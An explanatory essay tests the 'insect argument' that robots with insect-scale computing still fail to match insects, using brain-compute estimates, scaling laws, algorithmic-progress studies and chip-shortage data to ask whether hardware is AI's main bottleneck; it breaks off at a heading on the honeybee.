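# Is computing hardware the main bottleneck to human-level AI? The argument from robots and insects

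## The argument from insects and where it comes from

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on computing hardware, algorithms, data to learn from and, for robots, a body with sensors and motors. Forecasters of human-level AI, meaning AI that performs about as well as people across most tasks, disagree about which of these is scarcest. Some look to insects for a clue. Engineers can now give a robot more computing power than an insect's tiny brain seems to use, yet by a common judgement no robot copes with the world as well as a bee or an ant does. If computing power were what AI lacks, robots should already have caught up with insects.

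Set out in steps, this *insect argument* runs as follows:

1. If hardware were the main bottleneck in AI, machines with the computing power of a given animal would match that animal.
2. Machines have the computing power of an insect.
3. No robot matches an insect's goal-directed behaviour.
4. So something other than hardware is holding AI back.

"Main bottleneck" here means the input that would bring human-level AI closest if only that input were increased. Behaviour is goal-directed when an animal or machine chooses an action because of the result it expects, and changes the action when that result or its value changes.

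The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises has to accept the conclusion, but each premise is open to dispute. The computing power of an insect brain is an estimate, and people can disagree widely about what to count. The judgement about robots depends on which abilities one includes. The most important premise, the opening conditional, assumes that somebody would have used the available computing power to build an artificial insect if computing power were all it took.

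### How to count computing power

The usual unit of computing speed today is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. Older writers used "ops" (operations per second) or MIPS (millions of instructions per second). These units do not convert exactly, since one instruction may do more or less work than one multiplication. But low and high estimates for brains often differ by a factor of a thousand, so the mismatch seldom affects the conclusion.

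The difference between training compute and running compute matters much more. Training compute is the total computation used to produce a system. Running compute is what the finished system uses each second while it acts. A neural network that steers a walking robot may be trained in simulation for weeks on racks of chips, then run on one small chip inside the robot.

The claim that machines have an insect's computing power is about running compute, the amount of computation a brain or chip does per second. It leaves open whether anyone has used enough training compute to find a good program for the chip. For insects, evolution did much of the equivalent work over hundreds of millions of years. Someone who thinks hardware is the main bottleneck can therefore accept that robots have more than enough running compute and still argue that there is too little hardware for training.

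### Insect computers, insect minds

In the 1980s and 1990s, people used the comparison with insects to support the opposite conclusion. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, judged that the laboratory computers of the time roughly matched insect nervous systems, and that the best machines had minds closer to an insect's than to a person's. He thought this was remarkable progress for a few decades, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

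A decade later, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) made the same pairing in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He attributed AI's stagnation in the seventies and eighties, after so much early promise, to inadequate hardware.

To show how far short they fell, Bostrom estimated what a human brain does. It has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections between neurons. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second, and each signal carries perhaps 5 bits. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 bits a second, which Bostrom gives as 10^17 operations a second, counting one bit as one operation by convention. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire in step so that a signal stands out from the noise, and much of that traffic may be redundant.

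For the lower figure he borrowed a calculation from Moravec, which starts from the computing needed to do the retina's job. Engineers already know how to do that job on a computer, because the retina picks out edges in an image much as a robot vision program does. Moravec divided the computing required by the number of neurons in the retina, then multiplied by the number in the whole brain. The result was 10^14 operations a second for the brain, or about 1,000 for each neuron. Human performance would therefore take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second.

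AI researchers' computers had come nowhere near that. In a 1997 passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec wrote that their power had stayed at 1 MIPS, or 10^6 operations a second, for several decades, and he equated this with the power of an insect's brain. He explained that computing became cheaper every year, but budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the 1960s to million-dollar machines in the 1970s, minicomputers at a tenth of that price in the early 1980s, and personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. By these figures, they had been trying to reproduce human thought on, at best, a hundred-millionth of the necessary hardware. Bostrom wrote that the machines of the seventies had insect-scale power and had also reached "approximately insect-level intelligence".

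If that pairing is right, it supports the hardware view. In later discussions of AI timelines, some forecasters argued that since insect-like AI had arrived at about the same time as insect-scale computing, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-scale computing, which might be soon. The insect argument uses the same reasoning but starts from the opposite observation, that machines with insect-scale computing have not matched insects. Both camps expect behaviour to track computing power if hardware is what matters most, but they disagree about what the machines can do.

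The pairing is much less precise than the arithmetic around it, since Bostrom names no species, task or test. His comparison also changes. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), he writes that the AI efforts of the 1960s and 1970s ran on "less-than-cockroach" processing power, though two years earlier he had put those machines level with insects.

Moravec's 1 MIPS is also hard to reconcile with his own figure for the retina. At 1,000 operations per neuron each second, a honeybee's brain of roughly a million neurons would need 10^9 operations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, which is what Bostrom credited to a high-range PC in 2000. By that estimate, the 1 MIPS machines had a thousandth of the computing power of a bee's brain, and desktop computers reached insect scale only around the turn of the century.

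Moravec also cited personal computers as evidence that ability follows hardware. They reached 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, and "suddenly" machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. These gains were real and did arrive with faster chips. But they don't help much in deciding whether the earlier machines had been like insects, because insects don't read or transcribe speech.

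Bostrom expected that between 2004 and 2008 the best supercomputers would reach 10^14, the lower estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI. In a postscript of October 2005, he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred in recent years. This does not refute him, because he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and the real requirement might be nearer 10^17. Still, as in the insect argument, hardware that was sufficient by one respectable estimate had not produced the expected behaviour.

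Bostrom claimed that inadequate hardware had doomed the early attempts at AI, whatever else was wrong with them, but he never held that hardware was enough. Software was also needed, and he proposed to get it by copying the brain's learning rules and initial wiring and supplying rich sensory input. He offered "a wild guess" that neuroscience would take fifteen years to learn enough for this. Cameras, speakers and robotic arms already existed, and in his 2000 paper he called the problem of input and output "trivial", though people who build robots tend to disagree.

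In 1998 he doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons, because training time climbs so steeply with size. Developers now use the same method on far larger networks, with far more hardware. The problem he saw in the algorithm was at least partly a shortage of training compute, which supports the hardware view, although he was looking for evidence elsewhere.

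### Brooks and the layered robot

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to build robots with the competence of insects before attempting human-like intelligence. One of his reasons was that evolution took far longer to produce insects than to get from insects to people.

A typical research robot of the early 1980s worked in stages. Its sensors fed a program that built a model of the room, a planner searched the model for a course of action, and the motors carried out the plan. Each stage could start only after the previous one finished, and an error in the model spoiled every later stage. Brooks instead divided the problem into behaviours and gave each one its own short path from sensors to motors. He called this design subsumption architecture.

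A wheeled robot can be built with three layers of control. The bottom layer reads the distance sensors and turns the robot away from anything too close. With only this layer, the robot already works, sitting still until somebody approaches and then moving away. The next layer picks a new heading every few seconds, so the robot wanders while the bottom layer keeps steering it around obstacles. The top layer looks for open space in the distance and steers towards it. As long as it has something to steer towards, it replaces the wandering layer's random headings with its own. When it has nothing, the random headings take effect again.

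All three layers run at once without sharing a central model of the room. A higher layer can override a lower one's signals, which is where the name comes from. The lower layer does not depend on the higher, so an engineer can get the bottom layer working, leave it alone and build the next on top. If the top layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering without bumping into things.

Walking works similarly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Steve Potter* (2015), interview notes by the researcher Katja Grace, the neuroengineer Steve Potter described robotic legs that Brooks had developed. The legs respond to certain sensory signals and send one another messages that control the movement. Potter thought the idea could have come from neuroscience, but he was not sure it had.

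Short loops like these need very little computing, so Brooks's robots complicate the argument for every side. By organising the control differently, he got robots with modest processors to walk on several legs and steer around obstacles, as insects do. This suggests that design mattered more than computing power for these abilities. But a robot that turns from a wall because a sensor reading crossed a threshold does not select the turn for its expected result. Its bottom layer would still produce the turn if turning stopped being useful. A robot can therefore walk like an insect without affecting the premise about goal-directed behaviour. Brooks seems to have claimed only that his machines had important aspects of insect intelligence, or came close to it, but he judged that close enough to move on to a humanoid.

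### Marble, bees and butlers

The doubts about hardware came from people who worked on robots and brains. In March 2014 newspapers reported a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, who had recently become a director of engineering at Google, that robots would outsmart people by 2029. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, replied in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He wrote that Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, would not help. He compared thinking otherwise to believing that a cathedral takes only a lot of marble, when builders also need a design and the know-how to carry it out.

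Kurzweil could agree with all of that. The comparison shows that computing power is not sufficient for human-level AI, and hardly anyone in this debate has said that it is. Computing power could still be the bottleneck, just as a mason with perfect drawings could still lack marble. To rule that out, one has to show that there is enough computing power, and evidence about insects could be useful here. If computers have been powerful enough for years to match an insect's intelligence and nobody has managed to build a machine that does, the problem is probably the design or the builders' skill. Winfield does not make this argument or mention insects at all, and neither he nor Potter sets out the three premises.

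Winfield does describe what he thinks is missing. He sees intelligence as several kinds of ability, including the social ability to sense what others believe, rather than as one quantity. Engineers would have to design body and mind together, and they do not know how. An adult mind also takes years of development and nurture, which robotics had barely begun to study. And people can learn something, generalise it and apply it to a completely different problem, an ability he called fundamental and still elusive for AI.

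He was writing before large language models existed, so his verdict on generalisation needs checking against what came later. He closed by complaining that, as far as he knew, no very large research project was tackling these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, was shortlisted for a ten-year European programme but did not get the money. If no one has built a competent robot because too little effort has gone into it, the absence of one is weak evidence about either hardware or algorithms.

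Potter's pessimism came from neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' summary of his views, AI falls short in areas where the brain does well, such as working in real time in the real world. He suggested that designers of self-driving cars might study how a bee would respond in a similar situation. He expected that it would take more than a hundred years to build a robot butler that could convince people it is human.

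One of Potter's reasons concerns hardware. Computer designers try to shorten the time between a command and its execution. The brain may take some milliseconds longer, but Potter held that these delays evolved to suit the timing of events in the world and help the brain learn. If he is right, some of an animal's skill at acting in the world depends little on operations per second, and a faster chip would not provide it.

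He had also worked with hybrots, which are robots controlled by living neurons. One of them, Meart, used cultured rat neurons to control robotic arms that drew on paper, and it never got past a toddler's scribbling. This is weak evidence that neural tissue is not enough without the wiring a rat acquires by growing up as a rat, because a dish holds only a small fraction of a rat's neurons and a whole rat cannot draw either.

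The obstacles Potter names are human ones, but he does not rule out hardware as the limit. He says that neuroscientists and AI researchers seldom work together, and that funders rarely pay for work that falls between the two fields. He guessed that about 20 of the roughly 30,000 people who attend the Society for Neuroscience meeting want to create human-level AI.

His hundred-year forecast is also for something harder than what Bostrom had in mind. A butler that passes for human needs hands, balance and a convincing body. Bostrom was forecasting an intellect superior to the best human brains in fields such as science and social skill, and he left open what it would run on, so the two forecasts do not flatly contradict each other. The insect argument concerns creatures that fly, walk and forage, and it bears much more directly on the butler than on the intellect. Anyone who uses it against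 an early date for disembodied human-level AI has to explain why failing to build a machine that can forage should predict failing to build one that can do physics.

### A serious comparison or a quip

Forecasters have since disagreed about whether to take the early insect claims literally. A charitable reader can treat "insect-level" as a lively way of saying "pretty dumb". Bostrom offers no evidence that the AI programs of the 1970s were competent at anything an insect does. He was thinking about human performance on complex tasks, and his point that small computers could not deliver it does not depend on the insect comparison. Moravec may have had in mind only particular behaviours that simple machines can manage, such as following a scent trail or flying towards a light. On this reading, Bostrom's larger claim even held up fairly well. He blamed small computers for the failures of AI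 when few researchers expected much from neural networks, and more computing power turned out to be a large part of what those networks lacked.

A less charitable reader can accept most of this and still worry about the insect comparison. Moravec's remarks in *Mind Children* are brief, but they do not look like a joke. Brooks was certainly serious, since he built a research programme on the comparison, with walking and obstacle avoidance as his main measures. Around 2020, people were again describing new AI systems as roughly insect-level, this time based on loose analogies between insects and programs that learn by trial and error. The same label has been applied to the software of the 1970s, the legged robots of the 1990s and the learning systems of a generation later, so it cannot measure very much.

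People will probably conclude that machines match insects if they believe insect-scale computing has just arrived, pay most attention to what machines already do well, and never settle what would count as a match. A careful comparison on stated tasks would deserve more trust, and the early failures would be a poor reason to dismiss it.

The insect argument is open to the same suspicion in the opposite direction. Someone who expects robots to disappoint can just as easily compare a robot falling over with a bee in flight and conclude that robots fall short. "No robot matches an insect" is no more precise than "approximately insect-level intelligence" until somebody specifies which insect, which tasks, and what would count as a match.

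## What it means for hardware to be the main bottleneck

Hardware is the main bottleneck to human-level AI if adding hardware would now help more than adding anything else, such as researchers, data or better robot bodies. People who call hardware the bottleneck may instead mean that it is necessary, so that nobody will build human-level AI without a certain amount of it. Or they may mean that it is sufficient, so that human-level AI will follow with little extra work once machines are fast enough.

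The insect argument is evidence about whether hardware is sufficient. If a robot has as much computing power as a bee but behaves worse, then that much computing power is not enough for bee-like behaviour. Fast hardware may still be necessary, since the robot's failure is no reason to think a robot with a slower chip could succeed. Hardware may also still be the main bottleneck, because the failure doesn't show what the robot would do with a thousand times more computing power.

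To get from "not sufficient" to "not the main bottleneck", the argument also has to assume that extra hardware stops helping much once a machine has as much as the animal it is supposed to match. That would be reasonable if engineers' programs used computing power as efficiently as an insect's nervous system does, but evolution had a very long time to make insect brains efficient. A less efficient program might need a hundred times the computation to produce the same behaviour, and then a chip matched to the insect would be a hundred times too slow.

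### Hardware and software in numbers

Suppose an insect has one unit of hardware, H, and one unit of software, S, which together give it one unit of capability. Software here means everything in the program, including what it has learned. A robot has as much hardware as the insect, but its software is a quarter as good. The robot's capability depends on how hardware and software combine.

Under one simple rule, capability is the smaller of H and S (min(H, S)). Under another, it is the square root of their product (H^0.5 × S^0.5), so more of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other.

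| | H | S | min(H, S) | H^0.5 × S^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Robot with four times the hardware | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Robot with four times the software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under both rules, a robot with insect-scale hardware falls short of the insect. Faster chips would not help it under the minimum rule, while four times the hardware would close the whole gap under the square-root rule. The shortfall, which is the insect argument's central observation, therefore doesn't show which rule holds. To find out, somebody has to vary the hardware and see how the robot's performance changes, for instance by training a larger version of its program and running it on a faster chip.

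Under the square-root rule, quadrupling the hardware helps as much as quadrupling the software, so the rule alone doesn't identify a main bottleneck. The answer then depends on which is cheaper or quicker to quadruple. If chips can be bought but better software needs a discovery that may take decades, adding hardware is more useful, even though software is harder to get. Many disagreements about bottlenecks are partly about whether to compare inputs per unit, per dollar or per year of work.

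Hardware can also produce software, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need computers. Suppose, under the minimum rule, that each unit of laboratory hardware lets researchers improve the robot's software, S, by 0.05 a year. Raising S from 0.25 to 1 would take fifteen years with one unit and less than four years with four. The extra machines would not improve the robot on the day they arrived, so anyone who tested it with its software frozen would conclude that hardware was useless, even though the machines would shorten the wait by more than eleven years.

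So the inputs that the definition of a main bottleneck holds fixed must be things like the number of researchers and the data. They can't include the software those researchers produce, because helping to produce it is one of the main uses of computers. The hardware in this example is also in a laboratory, while the insect argument counts only the chip inside the robot.

### The case for computation

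Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), made the best-known case for hardware in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that methods able to use ever more computing eventually far outperform other methods.

His explanation starts from the falling cost of computing. During a typical research project, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to a better result is to build in what people already know about the task. This works for a while and then stalls. Over a longer period, computing gets far cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it do better.

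Sutton's examples come from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, when a program combined search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features such as edges to neural networks that learn nearly everything.

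This claim is about which methods work best as computing gets cheaper. It doesn't imply that hardware is enough, because search and learning are software that people had to invent. Programs built on expert knowledge behaved roughly as the minimum rule in the example above predicts. Once they contained the knowledge, more computing improved them little. Search and learning are valuable because they can keep turning extra computing into better results. Whether hardware is the bottleneck therefore depends partly on the method in use.

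Sutton advises against building simple ways of thinking about space, objects or multiple agents into AI systems, because he considers the world's complexity endless. He doesn't discuss Brooks, but engineers chose each layer of Brooks's robots. By Sutton's reasoning, such a robot would stop improving when its engineers ran out of layers to add, however fast its chip. If he is right, the failure of hand-designed robots to use spare computing power is weak evidence about robots that learn.

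Sutton chose his examples to make a point, and he doesn't count the projects in which extra computing was wasted. All four examples concern tasks where success is easy to score. The examples are good evidence that computing has mattered repeatedly over decades, but they can't show that it is the scarcest input in a particular year, or for a particular problem such as foraging.

Researchers later measured the relationship more exactly for language models, in what they call scaling laws. A model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power of its training compute C:

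loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, a is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest shrinks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent of 0.093 for small modern networks. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and removing half takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. A much-cited 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after one of its models, found an exponent of 0.154, at which removing half takes about 90 times the compute. The loss therefore falls steadily, but only with large increases in compute, and it measures how well a model predicts text, which is only an indirect measure of competence.

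The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold altogether, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch AI thinks scale is the dominant factor in AI progress.

Most of this growth came from spending. The cost of training has multiplied by 3.5 each year, while the computing a dollar buys has grown by only about 49% a year since 2023. Sutton's argument relied on computing getting cheaper. In Moravec's account, shrinking budgets cancelled out falling prices in the decades before 1990. Since 2020, rising budgets have multiplied the effect of falling prices. Researchers in the 1990s could not have seen what current methods do with a large budget, because they didn't have one.

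### How much comes from better algorithms

Compute and algorithms have improved together, so it is hard to say how much of the progress each produced. A common approach is to estimate how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one's performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this by first putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high capability score, and two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

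They then assumed that capability depends on training compute, F, in this way:

capability = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute, and b rises as training recipes improve. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with models of different sizes that share a recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

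The central figures suggest that hardware and software contribute roughly equally to progress, so neither is clearly the main source. Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.168 × log 5, or about 0.27 units a year, and better recipes add about 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 units a year by which leading models improved.

The central figures are uncertain, though. Ho and colleagues give a range from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year, mainly because the three LLaMA families imply different values of k. With compute held fixed, capability would rise by between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, which ranges from a small fraction of the observed progress to nearly all of it. The recipe also includes the training data, so some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from better text.

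The formula also assumes that a better recipe multiplies compute by the same factor for small and huge models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong and that they lacked the data to test it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, fitted statistical models in which new algorithms change the scaling exponent, and found the effect negligible.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the question experimentally and got a different answer. They trained small language models and removed innovations one at a time. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. These gains hardly changed with scale.

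The exception was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is a network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, while a transformer compares many parts of a passage directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a training run. At that scale, they estimated the total gain from algorithms since the LSTM at about 3,360 times. Most of it comes from the move to transformers, and a smaller share comes from the Chinchilla study, which found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

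If this is right, hardware and software are more closely tied than either simple rule allows. The transformer helps a developer with a large budget far more than one with a small budget, so part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from having more hardware. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Ever larger transformers of one recent design seem to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as a standard transformer, so by that comparison they make no progress.

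However, the largest networks in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 budgets is long, and a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues also had no proof that they had found the best settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence that the total is 3,360 rather than several times higher or lower.

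### Chips or algorithms sent to 1997

Two thought experiments illustrate what these figures mean for the definition. In the first, AI researchers in 1997 receive today's chips and instructions for using them, but none of the algorithms discovered since. In the second, they receive the algorithms without the chips.

The researchers with the chips would already have backpropagation, and the LSTM appeared that year. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would do about as well as a modern transformer trained with 4 × 10^18. The researchers would waste more than 99.9% of their computing power but still get a language model far better than anything else in 1997, provided they could find enough text. The web was only a few years old, so they might run out of text before they ran out of computing power.

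For some tasks, the old algorithms might fail at any affordable scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. An efficiency multiplier can only compare two methods that both work, so, as they warned, such figures leave out the progress that first made the task possible. The gain would be enormous if it were measured from a time before anyone knew how to do the task.

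The researchers who receive the algorithms would still have too little computing power. Counting one instruction as one FLOP, a personal computer of that year, at about 100 MIPS, would take just over three years to do 10^16 FLOP. At about that scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress since the LSTM may be worth only a 20-fold increase in computing power, or up to about 76-fold if better data and better ways of splitting up text are included. A researcher with one PC and modern algorithms could therefore do roughly what would otherwise have taken 20 to 76 PCs. That is a large gain, but still far too little to train a modern language model.

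Someone with a supercomputer could have done better. The fastest machine Bostrom mentions in 2000 ran at 10 million MIPS. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^20 operations, a fortieth of the 2023 budget, which might be enough to train a modest language model if the machine had enough memory. An AI researcher was unlikely to get the machine for a year, but one with algorithms known to improve with scale would have had a strong case for asking.

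Either gift alone would have helped much less than the two together, so a lack of chips and a lack of algorithms both held AI back in 1997. But the main bottleneck, as defined here, depends only on which single gift would have brought human-level AI closer. The chips seem likely to have done more, because people with vast computing power can look for better algorithms by trying them, while good algorithms help only indirectly with making chips. How much more the chips would have helped depends on how quickly experiments would have led the researchers to something like the transformer.

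### Computing for experiments

A final training run is a poor measure of how much hardware a system required. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from post-training, when developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to reason through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques allowed a tenfold cut in the compute for the earlier text-prediction stage with no loss of performance.

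Scarce hardware may have slowed the search for better software, even as that software saved hardware. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 small partly because working out how to apply the new techniques to a larger model would have taken more experiments than it had the time or computing for. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

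Economists ask how easily researchers can make up for a lack of computing by thinking harder. A team with few chips might choose its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Or it might have good ideas that it can't test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, described both possibilities with a standard formula for research effort:

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

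K is computing for research, L is the work of researchers, and γ sets their relative weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. As σ nears zero, the formula approaches a minimum rule. At σ = 1 with equal weights, it becomes the square-root rule. Above 1, replacement is even easier.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more computing per researcher if computing can replace researchers, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they found σ = 2.58, which would make computing and researchers good substitutes.

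They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments at nearly the scale of the best current models, which get more expensive as models grow. When they replaced K with the number of such experiments a company could afford, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under that assumption, adding researchers or making them cleverer would achieve nothing without more hardware.

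The data can't show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

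Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform. One reason for doubt is that the OpenAI researchers who published scaling laws in 2020 recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had worked with small ones. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already nearly eightfold in the smallest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, so a researcher working at that scale would almost certainly have noticed the advantage, even while underestimating how large it would become.

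*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more hardware. It finds that they probably could not set off runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues more confidently that software progress could keep accelerating with hardware held constant.

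*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of computing: running experiments, running AI research assistants, and training the next model. A shortage of computing for any of these could slow progress, and so could a shortage of human labour if AI can do only some parts of research. A laboratory can therefore have plenty of hardware for one use and too little for another.

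### Why a shortage of chips is weak evidence

AI companies say they can't buy enough chips, and the evidence supports them. Chip production began to limit the growth of AI computing in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. New factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features.

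Memory may have been the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough, and three companies make most of that memory. Late in 2025 an executive at one of them, Micron, called the gap between demand and supply the worst he had seen in 25 years. Electricity could become a limit too, since new chips would sit unused without enough power. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had tens of gigawatts of capacity by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

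Prices reflect the shortage of hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026. Demand has kept growing since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

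A chip shortage shows only that buyers want more chips than sellers can supply at the current price, not that hardware is the main bottleneck to human-level AI. Buyers want chips for many reasons. A company that has stopped making scientific progress would still want more chips if millions of customers were paying to use its existing model. If software were the limit under the minimum rule, each extra chip would earn money without bringing human-level AI any closer.

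Much of the world's AI hardware isn't used to develop human-level AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was used to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. These developers could get more computing by outbidding other users, so they are limited partly by money.

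AI talent is also scarce, and in 2025 Meta offered top researchers enormous pay. A shortage of memory chips therefore doesn't prove that hardware is the main bottleneck, because the same reasoning would apply to talent. An algorithm that no one has thought of may be the input that matters most, but nobody can order it, so it has no price or waiting list and can't show up as a shortage.

The absence of a shortage is just as unreliable as a sign that hardware is not the bottleneck. In the 1990s, any AI researcher could buy a personal computer from a shop. By Bostrom's and Moravec's figures, it was far too weak for human-level AI, but there was no shortage because few researchers knew what they would do with more computing power.

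## How much computing an insect brain needs

The second premise of the insect argument is that machines have the computing power of an insect. Researchers can't measure that power directly in a brain, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. A more useful question is how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does. Carlsmith (2020) tried to answer this question for the human brain in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts.

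Carlsmith looks for an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software, but may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to bridge the river, though a cleverer design might use fewer. The insect argument needs only an amount that is enough, because a robot whose chip exceeds it has enough compute to run the right software, whatever the true minimum is.

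### Carlsmith's method

A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it pushes the voltage of the next neuron up or down a little, and if the voltage climbs high enough, that neuron fires too. Carlsmith works out the cost of imitating the two steps separately:

FLOP/s = (synapses × firing rate × FLOP per signal) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first part covers signals crossing synapses. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP, partly because the effect of a real spike builds and fades over milliseconds, and one engineer estimates that modeling this rise and fall takes 40 FLOP.

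He uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, far below the 100 that Bostrom assumed, mainly because faster firing would take too much energy. According to one calculation he relies on, if neurons in the human cortex fired an average of 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The second part is the computing that determines whether each neuron fires. A very simple model does one operation every hundredth of a second, or 100 FLOP/s. A more detailed one uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how charged atoms pass through the neuron's membrane and take about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 10^6 FLOP/s. The two parts need about the same amount of computing, even though a brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, because the program updates each neuron at every step but processes a synapse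 only when a spike arrives.

For a human brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each part of the estimate comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith uses the same range for the total. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

This is close to Bostrom's range of 10^14 to 10^17, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most published estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and would all be wrong if that method is wrong. Carlsmith also checked his range in other ways, including Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, but gave those results less weight.

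### The honeybee

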